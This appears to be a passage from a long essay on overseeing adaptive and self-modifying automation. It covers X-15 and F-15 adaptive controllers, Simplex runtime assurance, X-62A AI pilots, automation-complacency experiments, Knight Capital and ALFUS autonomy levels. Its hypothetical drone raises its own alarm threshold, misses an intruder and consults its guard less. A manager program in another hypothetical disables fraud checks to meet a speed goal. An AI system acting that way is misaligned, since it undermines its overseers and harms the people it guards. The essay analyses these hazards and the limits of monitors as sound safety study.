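Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, asked whether a modern design would have saved Adams. They simulated the X-15 and the MH-96, and modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading and spun into a dive, much like the real one. With a "provably correct" adaptive controller in place of the MH-96, it recovered and completed the manoeuvre.

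They also claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such controllers, which goes well beyond what they simulated. They designed their controller to handle a loss of control effectiveness and tested it on that failure. The electrical fault in 1967 also corrupted the pilot's instruments, but the simulation did not include a pilot who could be misled by them. A proof of stability also does not cover human errors, such as people on the ground ignoring a warning light.

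NASA later replaced the single adjustable gain with a neural network on a modified F-15 fighter. The first generation of that project estimated the aircraft's aerodynamic properties in flight. *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems* describes the second as using dynamic inversion, which works backwards from the desired motion to the commands that should produce it. Neural networks then learned to correct any remaining difference between the desired and actual responses, "without regard to knowing the cause of the error".

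That makes the second design useful after damage nobody foresaw, but harder to oversee. An engineer can check an estimate of lift against what a wing can physically produce, but has no such check for a learned correction, which has no meaning apart from the error it removes. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes a test of this design in which the aircraft simulated a frozen stabilator, one of the movable tail surfaces, in flight. Pilots flew with and without the adaptation, which isolates what the learning contributes after that particular failure.

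### Software that manages software

Computer scientists took up self-adjustment for a different reason. Large computer systems needed too many administrators. In 2003, Kephart and Chess of IBM set out a vision of autonomic computing, in which systems "manage themselves according to an administrator's goals". Huebscher and McCann explain the name by analogy with the autonomic nervous system, which regulates digestion and pupil size without conscious thought.

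IBM Research's *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* (2005) shows the standard loop as four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that share a store of knowledge. Suppose an online shop's pages must load within one second. The manager program records a loading time of 1.8 seconds, finds that the servers are overloaded, plans to add two more and adds them. The four steps correspond closely to the four stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, but the loop controls another program and keeps its stored knowledge from one round to the next. It can therefore describe the drone's edit to its own alarm threshold, which did not change any of the drone's grades on the older four-stage model.

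Kephart and Chess have a person set the goals and the machine run the loop. This is sensible for routine adjustments, since an administrator who had to approve every extra server would become the bottleneck the system was meant to remove. But the goal may omit something important. A manager program could get the loading time under one second by switching off the shop's fraud checks, which repeats the mistake of Wiener's bottle factory faster. An administrator who reviewed this plan would refuse it, but one who had only set the goal would find out only after the shop had lost money.

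A person can require approval for some plans and not others. The shop might let its manager program add and remove servers freely but require approval before it disables a function or changes the knowledge it uses for later decisions. Someone then has to sort the possible actions in advance. Runtime assurance avoids some of this sorting by specifying which outcomes are unacceptable and letting the program do anything else.

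### A fixed guard around a changing controller

Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto at Carnegie Mellon University worked on the Simplex framework in the 1990s and 2000s, and *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* describes how an Air Force programme developed it further. The framework pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can. A monitor lets the capable controller run and switches to the simple one before the situation becomes unsafe.

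Suppose the drone must never cross the depot's fence. Its capable controller is a neural network that plans the patrol. The fallback brakes in a straight line and hovers, and engineers have proved that it decelerates at 5 metres per second squared or more. The monitor checks the distance to the fence several times a second. It has to switch while the fallback can still stop in time, so it uses the condition

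distance ≤ v × t + v²/(2a) + margin

where v is the speed towards the fence, t is the longest delay before braking starts, and a is the guaranteed deceleration. At the drone's top speed of 10 metres a second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a margin of 1 metre for errors in position, the switch has to happen 2 + 10 + 1 = 13 metres from the fence. If the monitor waited until the drone reached the fence, it would detect the violation perfectly and prevent nothing.

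The drone starts in a position from which the fallback can stop it inside the fence. At each check, the monitor allows the neural network to continue only if the drone will still be in such a position at the next check, whatever the network does in between. Otherwise the fallback takes over and stops the drone. The same reasoning applies at every check, so engineers can conclude that the drone never crosses the fence.

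The argument does not depend on how the neural network works. Engineers can retrain it, replace it or let it rewrite itself, and the conclusion still holds as long as the network cannot alter the monitor, the switch or the fallback. This makes human oversight much easier, because people can verify those three small components once and, where the fence is concerned, do not need to review any of the 120 daily changes from the earlier example. The monitor also reacts in a fraction of a second, whereas the guard needed 6 seconds.

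Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo (2024) at NASA formally verified the Simplex architecture, which they describe as an emerging way to bring machine learning and other unverified software into aircraft. ASTM International had first issued an industry standard for this in 2017. Under the current edition, *ASTM F3269-21* (2021), a safety monitor checks the "complex function", its effect on the aircraft, or both. If the function is not operating correctly or is driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor disengages it and starts a recovery function. Developers may use this method instead of, or together with, design-time assurance, which means establishing before flight that the software is correct. The standard's contents list, published by GlobalSpec, includes worked appendices on a machine-learning autopilot and on a neural network that adapts an unmanned aircraft's flight control. Following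 the standard does not guarantee that a regulator will certify the aircraft.

### What the guard leaves open

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) presents run time assurance as a way to ensure that unexpected behavior in a learning component does not affect system safety. This holds only for the kind of safety the monitor measures, and only if the monitor's numbers are right.

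If the heavier battery reduces the drone's deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, braking from top speed takes 12.5 metres instead of 10. The drone also travels 2 metres before braking starts, so if the monitor switches to the fallback 13 metres from the fence, the drone needs 14.5 metres to stop and crosses it. The monitor and the fallback both worked as designed, but the deceleration figure they relied on was out of date. A map with the fence in the wrong place would cause the same failure. A learning controller can make such errors more likely to matter, because it may learn that flying close to the limit improves its score and spend far more time there than its predecessor did.

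Some machines also have no safe fallback. A drone over an empty yard can hover or land, but an X-15 falling back into the atmosphere could not stop. An automatic monitor might have disengaged the MH-96 when the control surfaces began to oscillate, the step that Adams apparently forgot. But the fixed-gain controls would still have had to recover an aircraft that was upside down in a steep dive. The safety argument also fails, however well engineers have verified each part, if one electrical fault like the arcing motor can disable the capable controller, the monitor's sensors and the fallback together.

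Harm can also occur within the monitor's limits. The drone that misses a climbing man after raising its alarm threshold is still inside the fence and flying at a permitted speed. The monitor does not intervene because it does not measure missed burglars. To do so, it would need a simple, trustworthy way to recognise burglars, and if one existed, the drone would not need the neural network. For such harms, someone has to examine the change itself before it takes effect, for example at an admission gate.

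The number of times the monitor intervenes is useful evidence about a change. If the fallback took over twice a night before an update and forty times a night after it, the new controller is probably worse, even though every intervention succeeded. It may also be useless, since a drone that spends the night braking at the fence does little guarding. An engineer can read a weekly count of interventions in a minute, without understanding the network.

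### Machine-learned pilots on the X-62A

The US Air Force's X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft, has combined much of this work. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers from its Air Combat Evolution programme loaded their software into the aircraft in early December 2022 and flew it over several days. A parallel Air Force programme used the same aircraft. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December.

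In less than a year the teams progressed to mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. They began with defensive manoeuvres and later flew nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

The updates averaged about 4,800 lines of code per flight. A reviewer reading 10 lines a minute would need 8 hours to read that many, which is easily possible when 21 flights are spread over most of a year. But an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that the team could update its agents from flight data and fly them again "within hours", without airworthiness or safety issues. At that pace, reading an average update in full would take most or all of the time between flights. The official credited the speed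 to the design of the aircraft's safety trip system. If that is right, the trip system's approval matters most, because it has to hold for every later version of the agent.

These flights test software that people change on the ground between sorties, so they provide little evidence about agents that keep learning in the air. The same is true of the latest flights. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School had flown its missile-evasion agents through more than 100 test points. According to The Aviationist, the company called this evidence of "robust sim-to-real transfer", meaning that what the agents had learned in simulation also worked in the aircraft. This is the company's own claim, and it applies to the agents that flew. If an agent kept learning during those flights, a trip system could still keep the aircraft within its limits, but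 the agent would change between the first test point and the hundredth, so the first result would describe an earlier version of it.

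## What experiments found about human supervisors, from 1983

A runtime monitor handles the fast, well-defined part of supervision and leaves people to deal with the failures nobody specified in advance. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that this leftover work is harder than the job the machine took over. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Later researchers tested parts of her argument, mostly in simulators.

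### The work that automation leaves

Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. A practised operator moves a process to a new setting with a few actions, while one who has only watched for months overshoots and corrects, and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own actions. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace it. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. She reported a concern that the automated plants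 of her day depended on skills their operators had learned through manual control, which the next generation would not have.

Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm is therefore needed, but somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, as the MH-96 did on the X-15.

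Her most serious objection is that the person who monitors a computer's decisions "has been given an impossible task". A plant installs a computer because the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the operator disagrees, it isn't clear whose judgment should win, since inadequate human judgment was the reason for automating the decision.

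For the paper, Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and ran no experiment herself. She suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators. She argued that if a failure can develop within seconds, the response must be automatic, and that if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Where a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, she argued that the computer should work by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that is less efficient.

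These remedies take more work when the machine changes itself. Practice helps because the plant behaves the same way from one day to the next. An operator who trained on last month's version of a controller may have learned some reactions that are now wrong, and a simulator helps only if someone updates it along with the machine.

### Why steady automation gets less attention

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether people stop checking a machine that behaves consistently. In two experiments, 40 people operated a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. In the main task, they kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges for faults.

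*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described an experiment of this kind with 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred every 10 minutes, and the software usually corrected them within 4 seconds. When it missed one, the participant had 10 seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key. Participants knew that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

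The software's reliability stayed constant for one group. In every 10-minute block, it missed 2 of the 16 faults for half of this group and 7 of the 16 for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between 2 and 7 misses per block. The two groups performed about equally in the first block, but the second group did significantly better in every later one. After 40 minutes, it was catching more than 80 per cent of the faults the software missed, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. The researchers then switched off the automation for the last 20 minutes and left the faults unfixed. The constant group improved but did not catch up.

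The number of failures cannot explain the gap. Over any 20 minutes, the software missed 9 faults for the varying group and either 4 or 14 for the constant group, which also averages 9. People whose software missed 7 faults in every block did not do significantly better than people whose software missed 2, but with so few participants a modest difference could have gone undetected.

Parasuraman and his co-authors explained the result with what the psychologist Ellen Langer called "premature cognitive commitment". People form a view of a device when they first use it, and each similar encounter strengthens that view, so they have little reason to keep looking. This remains an interpretation, because the experiment measured how many faults people caught, not what they expected. Competing work also mattered, since in the 1993 paper people whose only task was to watch the gauges detected faults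 very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied.

Real automation fails far less often than this software did. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could also impair the response to a total failure when automation is 99 to 100 per cent reliable, but the experiment did not test that range. If so, the guard at the depot will watch the drone least closely after months of uneventful patrols, and any edit it makes to its own code then will get little scrutiny. Making the drone fail more often would not be a good solution. Bainbridge had already rejected adding computer failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system.

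### When the machine chooses the action

The complacency experiments varied how reliable the automation was, while other experiments varied how much of the task it did. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies of the second kind, with Linda Onnasch as first author. The meta-analysis tested the "lumberjack effect", named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. This is the prediction that more automation helps while the automation works but does more damage when it fails.

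The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each study from less to more automated and correlated the ranks with the results. A correlation of +1 means that a measure rose consistently with automation, −1 that it fell consistently, and 0 that there was no consistent rise or fall. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what the system is doing and what it will do next.

| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with more automation |
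|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The gain in routine work is the best supported of these results. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance, and in two studies workload was higher with more automation. The method records only which systems differed significantly and in which direction, not by how much, so a strong correlation means that an effect is consistent, though it may still be small.

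The trade-off was sharpest where automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action, which is the step from input to output functions in the four-stage model. Across the six studies that compared systems on either side of this step, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure is much less reliable than it looks.

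A plausible reason for the pattern is that guards may stop following the situation when the drone makes the decisions. A guard who has to choose between following a figure, lighting it up and raising the alarm must look at the picture and keep track of where the figure is going. If the drone chooses, the guard can stop doing both without any immediate penalty. When the drone then fails, the guard has to work out the situation before deciding what to do. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment consistent with this explanation. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified targets but they kept control of weapon release than when the computer did everything.

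If the finding holds, designers who worry about failures should keep people involved in choosing actions. This involvement would not make up for a display that hides the evidence, like the map with the red dot.

### Do the results hold for experts?

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that most of this evidence came from students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 studies had other participants, such as air traffic controllers and airline pilots. In those four, routine performance improved with more automation in one study, worsened in another and did not change in the other two. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found a loss.

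They also doubted that anyone can rank complex systems by how automated they are. They cited a report on airline cockpits, in which several airlines dropped rigid levels of automation because pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in different combinations. None of the studies in the meta-analysis compared, for instance, heavy automation of information with light automation of action, and its ranking rules gave no way to tell which of the two was more automated.

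Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear operating crews in a full power plant simulator. The crews worked through test procedures with different amounts of computer support. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, whereas the effect predicts a fall. The researchers also found neither the predicted loss of performance after failures nor the predicted effect on workload.

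Wickens and his co-authors replied that the experiment had not tested their claim, because a valve in the plant had failed, not the software supporting the crews. Software that keeps working may well help people deal with a broken valve. They added that the measure of situation awareness covered which readings mattered, not what the readings were, and that the crews rated themselves as more out of the loop as automation increased. With eight crews in each condition, the study might also have missed a real effect.

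The point about the valve is persuasive, and it matters a great deal here because a bad self-modification is a failure of the automation itself. But a flaw in one experiment doesn't show that the laboratory results apply to experts, and Wickens and his co-authors accept that this is an open question. Research on cars is unsettled too. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some earlier studies found poorly balanced workload in partly automated driving, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

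### Automation that changed during the experiment

In another experiment in the 1992 report, the automation changed while people were using it, though only by switching on and off. Another 24 young adults worked on the same three tasks. Eighteen did all three by hand for 10 minutes, had one automated for the next 10, and then went back to doing it by hand. They repeated this cycle four times. The other six had no automation.

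Automating one task improved performance on some of the others, though the benefit shrank with practice. People showed no lasting loss of skill when they took the task back. This is reassuring about brief interruptions but is little evidence about the months without practice that worried Bainbridge. The researchers also built small irregularities into the automated tasks, such as a target that drifted slowly. Participants reported about 50 per cent of these in tracking, 40 per cent in monitoring the gauges and 25 per cent in managing fuel. The researchers had avoided encouraging people to look for irregularities, so these figures apply to casual supervision.

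None of the experiments above had people supervise software that learned or received an update during the trial. In the complacency experiments, the programmers had scripted which faults the software would miss.

These experiments cannot show how people cope when a machine's correct behaviour changes. Participants watching the gauges always knew that a pointer away from the centre meant a fault. But a guard whose drone starts ignoring movement at the east gate has to decide whether it has learned to ignore foxes or has stopped recognising people. The experiments don't measure how well people can tell the difference, whether notifying them of the change would help, or how long their trust in the old version carries over to the new one. The complacency results suggest that visible changes might keep a supervisor alert, as varying reliability did, but that small, mostly beneficial changes might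 look like steady performance and encourage complacency.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A trading failure at Knight Capital in August 2012 shows what can happen when people supervise fast software just after a change. Knight was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. People, not the software itself, wrote and installed the new code, and one of them made a mistake. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

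Knight had an automatic router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. From 27 July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started on 1 August. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that notified Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

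At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending staff e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it could do serious damage, which was enough time to react, but Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

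Once the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. In the roughly 45 minutes it took to stop the router, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short, and lost over $460 million.

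Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. At that morning's average pace, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about a second, which is too fast for a person to react but not for an automatic cut-off.

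Knight also had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so they looked for the cause while the router kept trading. To try to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders carrying the reused signal kept arriving and activated Power Peg on those servers as well. Going back to the earlier version made things worse because the rest of the system had changed, and reverting a system's edit to its own code carries the same risk.

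Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges. The SEC (2013) concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the episode.

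## Autonomy levels for unmanned systems, 2002 to 2012

To decide how closely to watch a machine, people need some idea of what it can do without them. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels described how a person and a computer share one decision. From 2002, US military laboratories and civilian agencies tried to grade the autonomy of whole vehicles, so that buyers could specify a level and testers could check whether a vehicle met it.

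### The Air Force's control levels

Bruce Clough of the Air Force Research Laboratory set out an early scale, the Autonomous Control Levels, in his 2002 conference paper *Metrics, Schmetrics!*. His chart grades what a drone can do in each phase of Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop. In the summary given by *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020), radio-controlled aircraft are at level 0 and each higher level adds an ability. Three of the levels show the progression:

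- At level 1, the drone carries out a mission that people planned in advance, such as flying the same rectangle around the depot every hour.
- At level 2, it switches between several prepared plans as the situation changes. It might take a shorter route when the wind rises.
- At level 6, it starts to coordinate with other drones, for instance by dividing the yard between them.

Levels 3 to 5 cover faults and unexpected events that a single drone handles alone.

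Drones don't always gain abilities in the order that a scale like this assumes. For example, two drones that can divide a yard between them but crash when a motor fails have part of level 6 and none of level 3. The levels also describe only what a drone does in flight, so they don't cover whether its planning software has changed.

### What ALFUS measures

In July 2003, people from more than 20 US government organisations met at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work out a common scheme of autonomy levels for aircraft, ground robots, boats and submersibles. Huang (2006) observed in *The Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* that practitioners defined autonomy differently and had different ideas about how to measure it. NIST's notes from the third workshop describe a NASA scale from 1 to 8, with separate grades for observing, orienting, deciding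 and acting. Managers wanted to say "my vehicle is a 5", but the developers resisted combining the four grades into one.

After 17 workshops, the group published the first full version of its framework in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007). The paper defines autonomy as a machine's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act to achieve the goals that people assign to it. It calls these seven abilities "root autonomous capabilities" and stresses that the machine has to integrate them. For example, a drone that can perceive and plan still can't follow an intruder if it can't use what it recognises to plan its route.

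The definition alone doesn't say how much autonomy a machine has. Counting only how rarely it needs a person would produce odd results, because a washing machine needs nobody during a wash cycle and would rank near the top. ALFUS therefore uses three axes:

- Mission complexity covers, among other things, how many subtasks the mission contains, how closely machines have to cooperate and how much they have to replan on the way.
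- Environmental complexity covers obstacles, weather, terrain, radio interference and how fast the surroundings change.
- Human independence covers the share of the mission during which people intervene, the share of the plan they wrote beforehand, and whether they assign a whole mission or control individual movements.

The group proposed a general measure for the second axis, which divides the number of choices open to the machine by the number that would achieve its task. In an empty field every direction works, so the ratio is 1. If a drone can leave a cluttered room in eight directions and only two avoid the shelves, the ratio is 4. If none avoids them, the ratio is infinite. But a wide bridge and a very narrow one can both have a ratio of 1, so the group added a separate grade for how hard it is to carry out the correct choice.

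At first the group used "level of autonomy" for all three axes. It later kept that phrase for human independence, which is what people usually mean by autonomy, and renamed the three-axis concept "contextual autonomous capability". To show why context matters, Huang and colleagues ask whether an ant and a robot have the same level of autonomy if neither needs a person. Both might get the top grade for independence, but they do different things in different places. A drone that needs no help over the depot's yard may need constant help inside a burning warehouse, so its grade must come with a description of its mission and surroundings.

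### One drone, two missions

To score a machine, evaluators break a mission into tasks, grade the smallest tasks on every relevant metric, and average those grades up through the larger tasks to get a score for each axis. They can then average the three axis scores into a single number, although most of the group thought that number too simple to be informative.

The method for averaging scores was also unfinished. In Huang and colleagues' example from a scouting mission, a subtask scores 6 on a metric with a weight of 1 and 8 on a metric with a weight of 1.2. They divide by the number of metrics, calculating (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. A weighted average divides by the sum of the weights, which would give 15.6 / 2.2, or about 7.1. With their formula, a machine that scored 10 out of 10 on both metrics would get 11.

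The choice of weights matters more than this slip. Suppose the depot's drone patrols the yard at night and later helps firefighters search a smoke-filled warehouse. On patrol it plans its own route in simple surroundings, and the guard is busy with it for 10 per cent of the time. In the warehouse, the mission and the surroundings are much harder, and a firefighter steers it from point to point for 80 per cent of the time. ALFUS's reference table, which runs from 0 to 10, suggests roughly these scores:

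| Mission | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Search | 7 | 7 | 1 |

The overall score depends on how much each axis counts. The weights below are invented, and each result is a proper weighted average.

| Weights (mission, environment, independence) | Patrol | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 4.75 | 4.0 |
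| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 5.5 | 4.0 |

The drone looks more capable on the search with equal weights, but more capable on the patrol if independence counts for half. When the other two axes share the remaining weight equally, the order reverses once independence counts for more than about 0.43, not far above the one third it has under equal weights. Huang and colleagues concede that they have no settled rule for choosing weights, and until they have one they allow only 0 for an irrelevant item and 1 for everything else. The last row shows that even under this rule, an evaluator who considers the environment irrelevant reverses the ranking.

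They also concede that the axes overlap. Smoke makes the warehouse a harder environment and the search a more uncertain mission, so it can raise both scores. The group considered merging the two axes but kept them separate. It also did not agree on whether a mission's complexity depends on human involvement. If the firefighter plans every turn, it is debatable whether the drone itself has carried out a complex mission. Under the equal weights in the first row, the drone gets full credit.

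An average can also hide a weakness that makes a strength useless. A drone with excellent tactics can't use them if it barely recognises obstacles, and Huang and colleagues suggest taking the lower of the two scores in such cases. The separate scores are more useful to a supervisor than any average, since a 1 for independence shows that somebody has to stay at the controls.

### Adaptation without learning

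At the highest ALFUS grade, a machine completes the most complex missions without an operator, and understands and adapts to the widest range of environmental and operational changes. However, the ALFUS group could not agree on whether learning is a root capability and left the question to future workshops. Greater adaptability therefore raises a machine's grade, but the framework does not specify whether the machine itself may change.

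Two drones can receive the same score for handling fog even if one follows a rule its programmers wrote and the other retuned its own image recognition after earlier mistakes. ALFUS allows a machine's score to vary during a mission as conditions change. But if the machine's own software changes, a score from before the change may no longer be accurate in any conditions.

A harmful edit can raise the independence score. When the drone raised its alarm threshold and ignored the man climbing the fence, its proposals to the guard also fell from 12 to 3. If each proposal takes the guard 3 minutes during an 8-hour night, his involvement falls from 7.5 per cent of the time to 1.9 per cent. In the reference table, human involvement is between 6 and 35 per cent at level 7 and close to zero at level 10. The edit moves the drone towards the top of the scale because the drone consults the guard less.

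Huang and colleagues would reply that performance requirements belong in the mission's goals. A drone told to report every intruder has failed if it ignores one, however independent it is. That is a good answer, but the evaluator can count the failure only after finding out about the intruder.

Repeating the evaluation after every edit would take a lot of work. Huang and colleagues warn that grading a machine on all of its missions, in every environment it must handle, could take "an enormous amount of effort". That effort might be reasonable once for a new model, but the 20 drones in the earlier example made 120 changes a day to themselves.

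### The advice to abandon levels

In July 2012, the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, urged the Pentagon to stop debating definitions of autonomy levels and to stop using levels to guide design. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and concluded that they focused too much on the computer and too little on how it works with its operator.

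A vehicle's functions can also be at different levels, and the division of work can change from minute to minute, but describing autonomy in levels suggests that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. The Board thought many planners had misread Sheridan's levels as milestones for building better machines, and that this encouraged brittle designs, which work well in expected conditions and fail in unexpected ones. Extra staff then had to compensate for the designs' shortcomings.

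The Board had seen such problems in the field, but it also blamed them on the wartime rush to send drones into combat before anyone had worked out how to use them or trained enough people, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from thinking in levels. Part of the criticism also fits ALFUS poorly, since ALFUS can grade individual tasks and allows scores to change during a mission. The objection about operators fits it better, because less human involvement always counts as progress on the independence axis, even when the person contributes something the machine lacks.

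The Board proposed examining a design in three ways instead of using levels. Designers would first ask which decisions the software makes for each kind of user, from the person flying one vehicle to the commander of the mission. They would then ask how the division of work changes between launch, the main part of the mission and the return. Finally, they would consider five trade-offs, which the table below applies to the depot.

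| Trade-off | A question for the depot |
|---|---|
| Best results in expected conditions or resilience to surprises | Will a drone that ignores foxes also ignore a crawling man? |
| Efficiency or thoroughness | How often should it check that its route still makes sense? |
| Central or distributed action | Does one guard direct all 20 drones, or do they coordinate among themselves? |
| Local or global view | Does the guard need one camera picture or a map of the whole yard? |
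| Short-term or long-term goals | Are fewer false alarms this week worth a higher risk of burglary? |

The Board illustrated the first trade-off with surveillance drones. Planners had expected to keep 20 patrols in the air, but demand rose to 85 around the clock, more than the designers had allowed for. A single patrol often needed 170 people to support it.

When the drone changed its threshold, these questions would have been more useful than an autonomy level, because the first and last directly address the danger. But they don't produce a score, and a buyer can't write "resilient to surprises" into a contract without specifying which surprises and how to test for them. The Board called the framework a starting point.

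It also assumed that a vehicle's designers fix how independent it is. This assumption came from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that a program's information, computing time and algorithms limit what it can do. A drone that rewrites its own code has the same limits, but it can change its algorithms. Its designers then fix only its starting point and the parts it cannot edit.

### Is autonomy all or nothing?

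Newman (2020), in *Coming to Terms*, objects to levels for a different reason. In his view, a machine performs a task either under supervision or autonomously, with nothing in between. Designers build automation, which can have levels, and users turn it into autonomy by trusting it enough to stop supervising. A mission that looks partly autonomous is therefore a mixture of supervised and unsupervised tasks.

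For Newman, supervising means watching while being able and willing to intervene. A guard who watches the drone but has no recall button is only observing, so the drone is autonomous. It is also autonomous if the guard has a recall button but is asleep. This definition is useful for exposing nominal supervision.

But the two categories don't distinguish a drone that waits for approval from one that allows a 10-second veto. Both are supervised, though the guard has to work much faster with the second. The guard who was too slow to keep the drone from hitting the mast also counts as supervising it, because he was watching and was able and willing to press the button. To exclude him, Newman's definition would have to require that the intervention can succeed.

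He also argues that people should trust a machine until they have a reason not to, and then supervise it until it has re-earned their trust. A drone's change to its own code would be a sensible reason to resume supervision. The guard can follow this advice only if the drone, or something monitoring it, signals the change.

### Why levels survived

Autonomy levels remain attractive because buyers and builders need to agree on what a machine must do. According to Huang and colleagues, military users had struggled for years to express these requirements. They wanted shared definitions and a way to state how much autonomy they expected, in simple terms for decision-makers and in detail for engineers and testers.

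The depot company could, for example, require a human independence score of at least 7 in surroundings with a complexity score of up to 4. If both sides have agreed on the scales and how to measure them, a tester can check the drone against those numbers, which would not be possible if the requirement were only "highly autonomous". Huang and colleagues also propose estimating risk from the gap between the capability a mission requires and what the machine has. These uses need only the three separate scores, so the dispute over how to combine them matters less.

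ALFUS's vocabulary spread faster than its scoring method. By the end of 2007, other standards, including some for search and rescue robots, used or cited its terms. Huang (2008) revised the terminology in *Autonomy Levels For Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework, volume I*. This was a modest success, but teams that share a definition of "teleoperation" can avoid some expensive misunderstandings even if they never calculate a score.

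Some later military thinking followed the Defense Science Board's emphasis on collaboration. The U.S. Air Force has described "flexible autonomy", in which control of a task or an entire vehicle passes back and forth between the airman and the machine. But the Mitchell Institute's *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022) returned to numbered levels, proposing to grade Air Force drones from 1 to 5 separately for basic flight, mission tasks and teamwork with other aircraft. A drone could therefore receive a high grade for flight and a low one for teamwork, much as NASA's developers had wanted in 2003.

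While some researchers began measuring autonomy from a system's behaviour or code, others kept designing scales. *Autonomous Cooperative Levels of Multiple-Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (2024) reviews ALFUS before proposing levels for mixed groups of vehicles, and criticizes scales based only on human involvement as too general for systems with varied technical parts. Kumar, Derenick and colleagues (2024) proposed another set of levels for drones and hoped that the whole industry would adopt it. They acknowledged that people had been defining aerial autonomy since about 2002 and that they were adding to the existing definitions. Seven of the eight authors worked for Exyn Technologies, a drone company with a commercial interest in how the industry ranks its products.

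## Rules for systems that change after approval, from 2012

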